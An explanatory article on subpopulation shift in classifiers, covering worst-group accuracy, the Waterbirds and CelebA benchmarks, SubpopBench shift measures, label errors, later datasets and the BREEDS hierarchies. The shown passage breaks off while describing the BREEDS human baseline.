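# Subpopulation shift benchmarks and worst-group accuracy

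## What subpopulation shift is and how an average score hides it

Subpopulation shift occurs when the proportions of different groups in a machine-learning model's training data differ from those in the data it is later used on. For example, photographs of gulls may make up a tenth of the training data and half of the later data, and some kinds of photograph may be missing from the training data altogether. Researchers study the problem mostly in classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list. People tend to judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of inputs it labels correctly. Accuracy can be high even when the classifier mislabels nearly every example in some small group.

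Developers use three sets of labelled examples. They fit the model's parameters on the training set, then use the validation set to make choices such as how long to train and which candidate model to keep. They leave the test set until the end and use it to estimate performance on new inputs. Developers often create all three sets by randomly splitting one collection, so the test set has the same make-up as the training set. A good test score is then evidence of how the model will perform on more data of that make-up, but much weaker evidence of how it will perform on other data.

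Standard training means choosing the parameters that make the average loss over the training set as small as possible, where the loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Papers call this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, $(x_i,y_i)$ for the i-th input and its label, and ℓ for the loss. Every example counts equally in the sum, so a kind of example that makes up 1% of the training set carries 1% of the weight.

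### Groups and mixtures

To find where a classifier fails, an evaluator divides the data into groups, usually by combining the label with one attribute of the input. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) did this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* for two image datasets that later work keeps reusing. In Waterbirds, which they made by pasting cut-out birds onto new backgrounds, the label is "waterbird" or "landbird" and the attribute is a water or land background, which gives four groups. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, they used blond hair as the label and gender as the attribute. Background and gender are spurious attributes here because each is correlated with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it; a gull on a lawn, for example, is still a waterbird.

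The training counts below are those in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023).

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
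| CelebA | non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| CelebA | blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| CelebA | blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% |

A minority group is usually one with few training examples, such as waterbirds on land or blond men. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) instead uses the term for the smaller group within each class, so it counts non-blond men as a minority even though they have 66,874 images.

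Call the share of group g in the training data $\alpha_g$, and let $P_g$ be the distribution of examples inside that group: all the photographs of waterbirds on land that one might come across, say. The training data are then a mixture of the groups, and the test data are a mixture of the same groups with other weights:

$$P_{\mathrm{train}}=\sum_g \alpha_g P_g,\qquad P_{\mathrm{test}}=\sum_g \beta_g P_g$$

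Both sets of weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Subpopulation shift occurs when α and β differ. The shift is hard to handle because β is unknown at training time (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Mind the GAP*). If a classifier has accuracy $a_g$ on group g, its accuracy on the test mixture is $\sum_g \beta_g a_g$. This average can change with the weights even though the group accuracies stay the same.

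A group that is rare in training ($\alpha_g$ small but above zero) poses a very different problem from one that is absent ($\alpha_g=0$ while $\beta_g>0$). A developer can give more weight to examples from a rare group. Weighting every example by the inverse of its group's share, for instance, gives each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land a weight of about 86. An absent group has no examples to reweight, so the classifier has to rely on what it learned from other groups, as when it has trained on some breeds of dog and must recognise others. BREEDS, a family of test sets made from the ImageNet photograph collection, measures how well classifiers do this.

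In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use the term attribute generalisation for the case where a group is absent from the training data. They also separate three ways a group can be rare: an attribute is correlated with a label (spurious correlation), some attribute values are scarce (attribute imbalance), or some labels are scarce (class imbalance). One dataset can combine several of these. They list Waterbirds as having all three, and CelebA as having spurious correlation and class imbalance.

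### What a high average can conceal

A classifier that looks only at the background would label every bird on land a landbird and every bird on water a waterbird. On the Waterbirds training set, it would correctly label all 3,498 landbirds on land and all 1,057 waterbirds on water, which is 4,555 of 4,795 images, or 95.0%. It would mislabel all 184 landbirds on water and all 56 waterbirds on land, so its worst-group accuracy would be 0%. If all four groups had equal weight, it would score 50%.

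Splitting the score by label alone would not reveal this failure, because the classifier is right about 3,498 of the 3,682 landbirds and 1,057 of the 1,113 waterbirds, which is 95.0% of each class. Finding it also requires a record of each image's background.

On CelebA, a classifier can get a high average score without using gender at all. If it answers "not blond" to every portrait in the training set, it is right about 71,629 women and 66,874 men, or 138,503 of 162,770 images (85.1%). The average is high because most of the people are not blond, and a breakdown by label exposes the problem because the classifier is wrong about every blond person. Guessing from gender alone ("blond" for women, "not blond" for men) would score 55.1%, since just 24% of the women are blond. Gender predicts the label well only for men, 98% of whom are not blond.

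Suppose a classifier handles every woman and every non-blond man correctly but calls all blond men "not blond". Its accuracy is 99.1% on average and still 94.3% on the blond class, but 0% on blond men.

These classifiers are made up, but standard training does little to discourage similar ones. A one-point gain in accuracy on landbirds on land raises the Waterbirds training average as much as a 62-point gain on waterbirds on land. Trained networks fail in the same direction, though less completely. Sagawa and colleagues measured 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% on the worst group, using a network that had fitted every training image.

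### Worst-group accuracy and the worst possible mixture

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. To compute it, the evaluator sorts the test examples by group, works out the accuracy $a_g$ within each, and takes the smallest:

$$\mathrm{WGA}=\min_g a_g$$

The evaluator needs group labels on the test set for this. The classifier does not get to see them.

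The minimum group accuracy is a useful summary because it is also the lowest overall accuracy that any change in the group weights can produce. Sagawa and colleagues make this argument in terms of loss.

1. Fix the classifier, and let $L_g$ be its expected loss on group g. With four groups these are four fixed numbers.
2. On a test mixture with weights $q_g$, the expected loss is $\sum_g q_g L_g$. Each weight appears multiplied by a constant, so the expected loss is a linear function of the weights.
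3. Write $L_{\max}$ for the largest of the group losses. No $L_g$ exceeds it and the weights add up to 1, so $\sum_g q_g L_g \le L_{\max}\sum_g q_g = L_{\max}$.
4. The mixture that puts all its weight on the worst group has a loss of exactly $L_{\max}$, so the bound is reached.

The worst loss over all possible mixtures is therefore the loss on the worst single group:

$$\max_{q}\sum_g q_g L_g=\max_g L_g$$

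There is a geometrical way to see the same thing. The possible weights form a shape called a simplex, which is a line segment for two groups, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Each corner, or vertex, stands for a test set made up of one group only. A linear function has no peak in the middle of such a shape. It rises steadily in one direction, so it is highest at a corner. (If two groups tie for worst, the whole edge between them is equally bad, corners included.)

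As an invented example, a classifier has error rates of 1%, 20%, 40% and 5% on the four Waterbirds groups, in the order of the table. Its average error is 3.1% with the training weights and 16.5% with equal weights. Moving weight from any other group to waterbirds on land raises the error further, until that group is the whole test set and the error is 40%. Worst-group accuracy is therefore 60%, and no reweighting of these four groups can push accuracy below it. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the group with the highest loss also has the lowest accuracy. With other losses, this need not be true.

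Because of this equivalence, training can guard against infinitely many test mixtures by reducing the largest of a few group losses. In evaluation, the equivalence gives a lower bound on accuracy across those mixtures, but only under certain conditions.

This floor covers only mixtures of the groups on the evaluator's list. It also assumes that the distribution of examples within each group stays fixed, as *ProME* (2026) does when it describes subpopulation shift as a change in group proportions. If the examples within a group change, accuracy can fall below the floor even when α and β stay the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this by changing the make-up of the minority groups, for example the mix of bird species in the Waterbirds minority groups. Most of the competing methods lost a notable amount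 of worst-group accuracy, and on CelebA one method that had been slightly ahead on the original data dropped by about 35%.

The worst mixture is a test set containing only blond men, which few classifiers will ever face. If β is roughly known, the average accuracy under that β is a better measure, so worst-group accuracy is most useful when β is unknown. As a compromise, *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) uses the plain mean of the group accuracies, which amounts to assuming equal weights, and finds that this mean tends to rise and fall with worst-group accuracy.

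### Where the concern came from

Part of the concern comes from audits that broke accuracy down by demographic group. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that label a face as male or female. Two existing face datasets were 79.6% and 86.2% lighter-skinned, so they built a more balanced one from official portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians in six countries. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. As in Waterbirds, each group combines a label (gender) with an attribute (skin type). A group with a 34.7% error rate that makes up 5% of a test set adds only 1.7 percentage points to the average error.

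Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, called the combination of high overall accuracy and low minority accuracy "representation disparity", and pointed to earlier findings of it in face recognition, language identification and video captioning. They then asked what happens over time if a company keeps retraining a model on its users' data and users who get poor results leave. The badly served group shrinks, its weight α falls, and the next model fits it even less well. In their simulation, two clusters of users start with 1,000 each, and the classifier is about equally accurate on both. Because of chance differences between rounds, after 500 rounds almost no data come from one of the clusters, and its loss is high. Here the model itself causes the subpopulation shift. Hashimoto and colleagues also wrote the population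 as a mixture and aimed to control the largest group loss, while assuming that nobody knows who belongs to which group. They noted that once a group's share goes to zero, no algorithm can control its loss, which is the absent case again.

AI safety research also addresses distribution shift. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed it among five practical research problems behind accidents in machine learning. They gave the example of a cleaning robot whose strategies work in the office where it learned them but may be dangerous on a factory floor. They worried mainly about bad decisions that are silent and hard to predict. The problem they described is broader than subpopulation shift because the new inputs may be very different from anything in training, whereas subpopulation shift in its basic form changes only how much weight each subpopulation has.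 Yang and colleagues nonetheless cite that agenda in introducing their benchmark, and *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches particular causes of distribution shift with particular safety problems.

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues, including Hashimoto, took up the worst-group objective but dropped the assumption that the groups are unknown. They chose the groups in advance, using prior knowledge of which attributes were likely to mislead a model. This made it possible to measure the failure on a fixed test set.

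## Test sets with rare groups: Waterbirds, CelebA and their successors

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds from two existing photograph collections to control the background behind each bird. The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which covers 200 species and includes a mask for each photograph marking the bird's pixels. The backgrounds come from Places, a large database of scenes sorted by type.

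1. They sorted the species into two classes. Seabirds (albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin, tern) and waterfowl (gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot, Pacific loon) became waterbirds. Every other species became a landbird.
2. They kept CUB's own division into training and test photographs, and moved a random 20% of the training photographs into a validation set.
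3. They cut each bird out along its mask and pasted it onto a new scene. Water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and land scenes are bamboo forests and broadleaf forests.
4. In the training set they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 5% on land, and did the reverse for landbirds. In the validation and test sets they divided each class evenly between the two backgrounds.

Rudner and colleagues list the resulting counts, along with those for CelebA.

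| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | non-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | non-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
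| CelebA | blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

The even split leaves enough test images to measure accuracy on the small groups. The test set has 1,284 waterbirds, and a 95/5 split would have put about 64 of them on land instead of 642. Landbirds still make up 4,510 of the 5,794 test images, so a classifier that always answered "landbird" would get 77.8% right, while one that used only the background would get 50%. Because the group proportions in the test set are neither even nor the same as in training, Sagawa and colleagues report an average reweighted to the training proportions.

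The validation set is unusual too. It holds 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set, whereas a random fifth of a 95/5 collection would hold about 13. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the validation set so that they could compare training methods under stable settings, and they expect tuning to be harder and noisier when the validation set is as skewed as the training data. Developers who report Waterbirds scores therefore have better validation data than most projects do.

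The choice of scenes also narrows what Waterbirds tests. Its land backgrounds are all forest, so the waterbird-on-land group contains images such as pelicans among bamboo. It has no gulls in car parks or ducks on lawns, which are the cases a deployed bird classifier would meet.

### CelebA and its recorded attributes

CelebA contains 202,599 celebrity portraits, each labeled with yes-or-no attributes. Sagawa and colleagues used two of these attributes, "blond hair" as the label and "male" as the spurious attribute, and kept the official training, validation and test sets. They could not create more photographs of blond men, so this group is as rare in the test set as in training. It has only 180 test images, so misclassifying one lowers the group's accuracy by 0.56 percentage points.

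CelebA barely contains a subpopulation shift in the ordinary sense. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training set and 0.90% of the test set. Rudner and colleagues write that blond people are a larger share of the test set than of the training set, but their counts give 13.3% of the test set and 14.9% of the training set. An evaluator creates the shift by reporting accuracy on blond men alone. Average accuracy on the test set is close to what it would be if nothing had changed since training.

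CelebA's labels are open to doubt for several reasons. The negative hair class has no clear meaning. Sagawa and colleagues call it "dark" and Rudner and colleagues at one point call it "brown", but the label means only that the blond attribute is absent, so the class also includes people with grey or red hair and bald people. Blond has no sharp boundary, and lighting or dye can change a portrait's label. The "male" attribute is an annotator's choice between two values based on a photograph, so it measures how someone looked to the annotator and may differ from how that person identifies.

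Even a low rate of labelling errors could seriously distort measured accuracy on the smallest group. If annotators had wrongly marked 1% of the non-blond men as blond, about 75 of the 180 test images of "blond men" would show men who are not blond. A classifier that judged those 75 correctly would lose 42 points on its worst group. The same error rate in the other direction would remove about two blond men from the group. The true error rate for these two attributes in the test set may be higher or lower, but the example shows why a rare group needs cleaner labels than a common one. Yang and colleagues list possible mislabelling, in both labels and attributes, among the effects their benchmark leaves out.

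### Four kinds of shift and how to measure them

Waterbirds and CelebA are often grouped together as tests of spurious correlation, but a classifier faces a different mix of difficulties in each. Yang and colleagues separate these in the framework behind SubpopBench, their benchmark of 12 datasets. They treat an input x as made up of core features, $x_{\text{core}}$, which belong to the label (the shape of the bird), and an attribute a, which does not (the background). Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label into three factors:

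$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

The first factor, the evidence from the bird itself, is assumed to stay the same between training and testing. The second factor reflects any bias from the attribute, and the third reflects any bias from how common each class is. If the attribute is independent of the label, the second factor equals 1 and drops out. Each kind of shift is defined by a condition on the second or third factor.

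| Kind of shift | Condition in the training data | Condition in the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | $p(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})\gg p(a\mid x_{\text{core}})$ | the two are equal |
| Attribute imbalance | $p(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})\gg p(a'\mid y,x_{\text{core}})$ | the two are equal |
| Class imbalance | $p(y)\gg p(y')$ | the two are equal |
| Unseen attributes (attribute generalisation) | $p(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})=0$ for some a | above zero for every a |

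In spurious correlation, an attribute value is much more common with one label than it is overall. In attribute imbalance, one attribute value is much more common than another within the same label. The last row covers absent groups.

As written, the first condition makes sense only where the core features leave some doubt about the label, for example because the bird is small or blurred. If the core features fully determine the label, knowing the label adds no information, and the two sides of the condition are equal even in a heavily biased dataset. When Yang and colleagues measure the shift in real datasets, they drop $x_{\text{core}}$ and compare the attribute with the label directly.

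Dividing the formula for one label by the formula for another gives the odds between them, and the group counts supply the class and attribute factors. For a Waterbirds photograph with a forest behind the bird, the class factor is 3.3, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by that ratio in the training set. The attribute factor is 18.9, because a land background is that many times as common among landbirds as among waterbirds. Multiplied together, these give odds of 62 to 1 against "waterbird" before the bird's appearance is considered. For a portrait of a man in CelebA, the class factor is 5.7 and the attribute factor is 8.4, which gives 48 to 1 against "blond". For a woman, the odds against "blond" are only 3.1 to 1.

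A classifier that learned these proportions exactly would need very strong evidence from the bird or the hair to overcome them. In Waterbirds, most of this disadvantage comes from the background, whereas in CelebA the rarity of blond hair and its link with gender contribute more equally. On the Waterbirds test set, where each class is split evenly between land and water backgrounds, the attribute factor falls to 1 and only the class imbalance remains.

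To compare datasets, Yang and colleagues reduce each of the first three kinds of shift to a single number. For spurious correlation they use mutual information, which measures how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. It is zero when the two are independent. For the two kinds of imbalance they use entropy, written H, which is highest when all values are equally common:

$$I(A;Y)=\sum_{a,y}p(a,y)\log\frac{p(a,y)}{p(a)\,p(y)},\qquad H(Y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

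They then rescale both to run from 0 to 1. Normalised mutual information is $2I(A;Y)/(H(A)+H(Y))$, where 1 means that attribute and label are perfectly correlated. Normalised entropy is $H(Y)/\log k$ for k classes, where 1 means that the classes are balanced. They apply the same entropy formula to the attribute values.

Yang and colleagues measured a normalised mutual information between label and attribute of 0.67 for Waterbirds, by far the highest of their datasets, and 0.11 for CelebA. The normalised entropy of the attribute is 0.82 for Waterbirds and 0.98 for CelebA, because CelebA has nearly as many men as women. The normalised entropy of the label is 0.78 for Waterbirds and 0.61 for CelebA. These figures match the kinds of shift that Yang and colleagues list for each dataset. CelebA has the weaker spurious correlation and the stronger class imbalance.

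The attribute imbalance in Waterbirds largely results from its spurious correlation and class imbalance. If the dataset had equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds and kept its 95/5 rule, land and water backgrounds would be equally common and the attribute entropy would be 1.

The group counts reproduce the published figures only if the raw mutual information (0.37 for Waterbirds) is computed with natural logarithms and the raw entropies (0.82 and 0.78) with base-2 logarithms. Putting those three numbers into the formula without converting them to the same units gives 0.46 instead of the correct 0.67.

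For unseen attributes, Yang and colleagues only check whether the test set has any group that the training set lacks, without measuring the degree of shift. They deliberately created this condition when adapting NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in six contexts such as grass, water and dim light. They set aside 25 validation and 50 test images for each pairing of object and context, and removed from training every pairing with fewer than 75 images. In ImageNetBG, models are similarly trained on ordinary photographs and tested on the same nine classes of object with the backgrounds swapped.

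### MetaShift, MultiNLI and CivilComments

Published comparisons often include three other datasets alongside Waterbirds and CelebA. The version of MetaShift used in these comparisons contains photographs of cats and dogs, with the cats more often indoors. MultiNLI and CivilComments are text datasets. The figures below come from Yang and colleagues.

| | MetaShift | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
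| Task | cat or dog | does one sentence entail, contradict or leave open another | is an online comment toxic |
| Attribute | indoor or outdoor background | whether a negation word appears | which of eight demographic identities the comment mentions |
| Training examples | 2,276 | 206,175 | 148,304 |
| Smallest training group | 196 (8.6%) | 1,521 (0.7%) | 1,003 (0.7%) |
| Test examples | 874 | 123,712 | 71,854 |
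| Normalised mutual information | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Normalised attribute entropy | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Normalised class entropy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Kinds of shift listed | spurious correlation | attribute imbalance | attribute and class imbalance |

MetaShift has the mildest group imbalance of the three, with 8.6% of the training set in its smallest group. Its photographs show real scenes, unlike those in Waterbirds.

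Sagawa and colleagues made a new split of MultiNLI because its official test set is available only through online leaderboards, which do not report accuracy by group. They pooled the training and development sets, shuffled them, and allotted 50% to training, 20% to validation and 30% to testing. They gave validation and testing a larger share than usual so that the rare groups would have enough examples. The smallest group, entailment with a negation word, has 886 test examples, nearly five times as many as CelebA's blond men.

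Sagawa and colleagues chose MultiNLI as a case of spurious correlation because crowdworkers tended to use words such as "never" and "nothing" when writing contradictory sentences. Yang and colleagues list it only under attribute imbalance. They differ because negation words are rare in the training set but strongly associated with contradiction. Only 7.1% of the examples contain one, but 76% of those are contradictions. Mutual information averages over the whole dataset, so it is low for a strong but rare cue. Yang and colleagues also report Cramér's V, which is 0.25 for MultiNLI and 0.31 for CelebA. These values are proportionally much closer than the mutual information values of 0.04 and 0.11. An evaluator who relied on mutual information alone could easily overlook such a cue.

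These measures also depend only on the labels and attributes, so they don't show whether a model can detect the attribute in the input, which it must do to exploit the correlation. Yang and colleagues expect that models can detect backgrounds and individual words easily enough in the datasets they examined.

### Wrong labels in Waterbirds

Published class lists for Waterbirds count the Eastern Towhee as a waterbird, although it is a sparrow-like bird of thickets and woodland edges and fits none of the types of seabirds and waterfowl that Sagawa and colleagues list. The most likely explanation is a text search for "tern", which is on their list and also appears in "Eastern" and "Western". Among the 200 CUB species, the landbirds with "tern" in their names are the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee.

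*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* reports that three species labelled as waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset should be landbirds, and credits the discovery to earlier work from 2022. An unexpected result gave reason to check the labels. The paper uses a version of Waterbirds in which the waterbirds on land are waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing. This change should have made the task harder, but Group DRO, a training method that tries to lower the loss on the worst group, scored 91.7% worst-group accuracy on the new version and 90.6% on the original. The higher score would make sense if the original contained mislabelled birds that were left out when birds were selected by type.

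CUB has about 29 test photographs per species, so three landbird species mislabelled as waterbirds account for about 87 of the 1,284 test images labelled "waterbird", or roughly 7%. If those images are spread evenly over the two backgrounds, a classifier that identified every bird correctly would score around 93% on waterbirds on land. In training, about four of the 56 images labelled as waterbirds on land would actually show landbirds on their usual background. A method that gives extra weight to this rare group gives the same weight to those four images.

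Correcting the labels of three species in Waterbirds raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 94.1% and that of the paper's own method from 90.8% to 95.1%. Average accuracy also rose, from 92.7% to 94.7% for Group DRO and from 92.6% to 96.3% for the paper's method. These are means over three training runs. On the uncorrected labels, the seven best methods compared had worst-group accuracies between 88.5% and 90.8%, a range smaller than either method's gain from the correction. Worst-group results on the two versions are not comparable, so evaluators need to state which labels they used.

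In *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC*, a study of why classifiers confuse similar species, Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues (2020) cite an earlier finding that about 4% of CUB's species labels are wrong. They used the corrected labels to build a cleaned version, CUB++, and removed 252 photographs (119 for training and 133 for testing) of birds that belonged to none of the 200 species. All ten kinds of model they tried scored 2 to 3 points higher on CUB++.

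Only some of this noise affects Waterbirds, because a gull recorded as the wrong species of gull is still a waterbird. The 2 to 3 points can't be applied to a two-way choice, because they come from a task with 200 possible answers, where confusing two gulls counts as an error. Correcting the three misfiled species still leaves the errors in which a waterbird was recorded as a landbird species, or the reverse.

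### Pasted birds and real backgrounds

Pasting is another possible flaw in Waterbirds. A bird cut out along a mask has a hard outline, and its lighting, sharpness and scale may not match the background. Every image is a composite, so these artifacts don't reveal the label, but they could change how hard the task is. The outline may make the bird easier to separate from its surroundings than in a real photograph, while the mismatches may confuse a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. Because these effects work in opposite directions, it is hard to tell whether Waterbirds overstates or understates how much a classifier would depend on backgrounds in practice.

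One way to avoid the problem is to use photographs with their original backgrounds. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, used this approach to test multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. They wanted to know whether correcting a model's answer about one photograph teaches it about the bird or about the scenery. They took CUB photographs, kept the habitat label for each species, and had a vision-language model record whether the background was land or water. They then collected 500 images for which the model under test gave the wrong habitat, corrected its answer on each, and tested it on another photograph of the same species.

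Background still affected accuracy on these unedited photographs. After plain fine-tuning on the corrections, the model was right on 85.2% of the new images overall but only 60.9% of waterbirds on water. With a second editing method, LiveEdit, overall accuracy was 83.8%, and the worst group was landbirds on water, at 67.7%. Blanking out the background raised overall accuracy to 87.8% for fine-tuning and 92.4% for LiveEdit.

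After fine-tuning, the weakest group is waterbirds on water, which is an easy group in Waterbirds. This may be partly because the 500 corrections all came from the model's own mistakes, and so differed in make-up from a normal training set. Evaluators working with real photographs therefore can't assume in advance which group will come out worst.

Real backgrounds are also harder to control. The size of each group depends on where people happened to photograph birds, and a shoreline is hard to classify as land or water. When the model that labels the backgrounds makes a mistake, it puts the image in the wrong group.

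### Later sets and the faults they address

SpuCo is a software package from 2023 with two datasets that address different complaints about Waterbirds. SpuCoAnimals addresses its small size and its use of birds pasted onto backgrounds. It consists of ImageNet photographs in four classes, each with a usual setting: landbirds on land, waterbirds on water, small dogs indoors and big dogs outdoors. No pasted outline gives away the object, and there are far more images than the 4,795 in the Waterbirds training set. SpuCoMNIST addresses the lack of experimental control. It places handwritten digits on backgrounds that go with particular digits, and the experimenter can vary how easy the background is to learn and how noisy the labels are. It is much less realistic than SpuCoAnimals, but it lets a researcher change one property at a time, which a fixed collection of photographs doesn't allow.

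UrbanCars drops the assumption that there is only one spurious attribute. The task is to classify cars as urban or country by body type. In training, the label correlates with both the background scene and an extra object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant in the city or a cow in the country. Each attribute matches the label 95% of the time. If the matches are independent, both attributes match the label for 90.25% of the training cars, only the object matches for 4.75%, only the background matches for 4.75%, and neither matches for 0.25%.

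A method that teaches a model to ignore the background may make it rely more on the extra object. A dataset with a single attribute would miss this, because a score based on background groups alone would show only an improvement. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, citing earlier evidence that reducing reliance on one spurious attribute can increase reliance on another, and note that their benchmark considers only one attribute at a time. UrbanCars still has the other fault of Waterbirds, because its images are also made by pasting cut-out cars and objects onto scenes.

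Stylized Meta-Album provides far more groups than Waterbirds and CelebA, which have four each, or MultiNLI, which has six. A real application may have hundreds of combinations of label and circumstance. The benchmark starts from 12 image-classification datasets covering subjects such as plants, animals, textures and human actions. It uses style transfer, a technique that redraws one image in the colours and textures of another, to give each class many different appearances. This produces 4,800 groups, each pairing a subject with a style. Evaluators can choose how many groups to include and how rare each one is, so they can test whether a ranking of training methods on four groups still holds on many more. With so many groups, the lowest group accuracy is more likely to come from a group that did badly by chance, so Stylized Meta-Album proposes averaging over several of the worst groups instead.

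## Test sets with unseen groups: the BREEDS hierarchies

Waterbirds and CelebA include training images from every group, but BREEDS includes none from its test groups. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) designed it to test whether a network that learned the category "dog" from poodles and terriers would recognise a Dalmatian as a dog.

BREEDS uses each image's ImageNet class as its group label. Many of the 1,000 classes are as narrow as a single breed or species, so several can be pooled under a broad label as its known subpopulations. The model predicts the broad category, called a superclass, and the ImageNet classes inside it are its subclasses. Half of the subclasses form the source domain, which supplies the training images. The rest form the target domain, which is used only for testing. In the mixture notation, $\alpha_g=0$ for every target subclass and $\beta_g=0$ for every source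 subclass.

The BREEDS benchmarks can be built without making composite images or collecting new photographs. Source and target images come from the same collection, so a change of camera, website or labelling team is unlikely to explain a drop in accuracy.

### Repairing WordNet

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy by meaning. Santurkar and colleagues could not use that hierarchy unchanged because it often groups things that look nothing alike, such as umbrellas and roofs, which both fall under "covering". An earlier attempt to group ImageNet classes automatically from WordNet produced a "covering" superclass that included window shades, pyjamas, running shoes and football helmets. That superclass shared 49 ImageNet classes with another superclass, "commodity", so a picture of a jersey had two correct labels.

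WordNet is also uneven. Its branch for dogs is 25 times as large as its branch for cats, so two nodes at the same depth can differ greatly in how specific they are. Santurkar and colleagues went through the hierarchy by hand and changed it with four operations:

- Collapse a node: remove it and link its parents directly to its children. This takes out a needless layer and keeps the rest of the structure.
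- Insert a node above: add a dummy parent, which pushes a branch one level further from the root.
- Delete a node: remove it together with all its links.
- Add an edge: attach a node to a new parent, for example when deletion has left it without one.

"Covering" was a candidate for deletion because the word doesn't describe appearance. One of the finished tasks puts umbrellas under "accessory", and another has "roof" as a superclass, with domes, vaults, thatch and tiles as its subclasses. "Dog" is now at the same level as "cat" and "flower". Santurkar and colleagues also dropped some ImageNet classes that did not fit anywhere in the hierarchy. Every node in the resulting hierarchy has exactly one parent, so no image belongs to two superclasses at the same level.

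The repaired tree still groups some classes oddly. The "footwear" superclass in one task includes knee pads and the maillot, a tight one-piece garment, and the "ball" superclass in another includes punching bags. If a model fails to generalise from volleyballs and punching bags to ping-pong balls, the failure is partly due to a doubtful category.

### Building the four tasks

Once the tree is ready, a program can do the rest.

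1. Choose a distance from the root and take every node at that depth as a superclass. The evaluator can also restrict the choice to one branch, such as living things.
2. Drop any superclass with too few subclasses, and draw the same number of subclasses at random from each of the others, so that the dataset is balanced.
3. Split each superclass's subclasses at random into two equal halves, source and target.
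4. Train on ImageNet's training images for the source subclasses. Test on ImageNet's validation images, which number 50 per class, once for the source subclasses and once for the target subclasses.

Santurkar and colleagues made four tasks this way. The last column follows from the 50 images per class.

| Task | Branch of the tree | Level | Subclasses per superclass (source + target) | Examples of superclasses | Target test images |
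|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | everything | 3 | 20 (10 + 10) | mammal, appliance | 6,500 |
| Entity-30 | everything | 4 | 8 (4 + 4) | fruit, carnivore | 6,000 |
| Living-17 | living things | 5 | 4 (2 + 2) | ape, bear | 1,700 |
| Non-living-26 | non-living things | 5 | 4 (2 + 2) | fence, ball | 2,600 |

The number in each name is the number of superclasses, and the level is their distance from the root, so a higher level means narrower categories.

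In Living-17, the "fox" superclass has four subclasses. The random split put grey foxes and Arctic foxes in the source domain and red foxes and kit foxes in the target domain. The network trains on about 2,600 photographs of grey and Arctic foxes labelled only "fox", and on about as many for each of the 16 other superclasses. The training photographs of wolves show coyotes and red wolves, and those of dogs show bloodhounds and Pekinese. The test set includes 50 photographs labelled as red foxes and 50 labelled as kit foxes, and for these the only correct answer among the 17 superclasses is "fox".

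Grey foxes are grizzled and Arctic foxes are often white, so the network learns little from them about orange fur. Arctic foxes also tend to appear on snow. A network that relied on coat colour or snow would do well on new photographs of the source foxes and badly on the target ones. The evaluator knows exactly which subclasses changed between training and testing, but cannot tell from the score whether the animal or its surroundings caused the errors.

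### The human baseline

A drop in accuracy means little if the source and target halves of a superclass have nothing visible in common. To rule this out, Santurkar and colleagues gave the tasks to crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw 20 source images from each of two randomly chosen superclasses, grouped by superclass but without the names, and then assigned 12 new images to one of the groups. Each superclass was paired with three others, and three workers did each task for 15 cents each.

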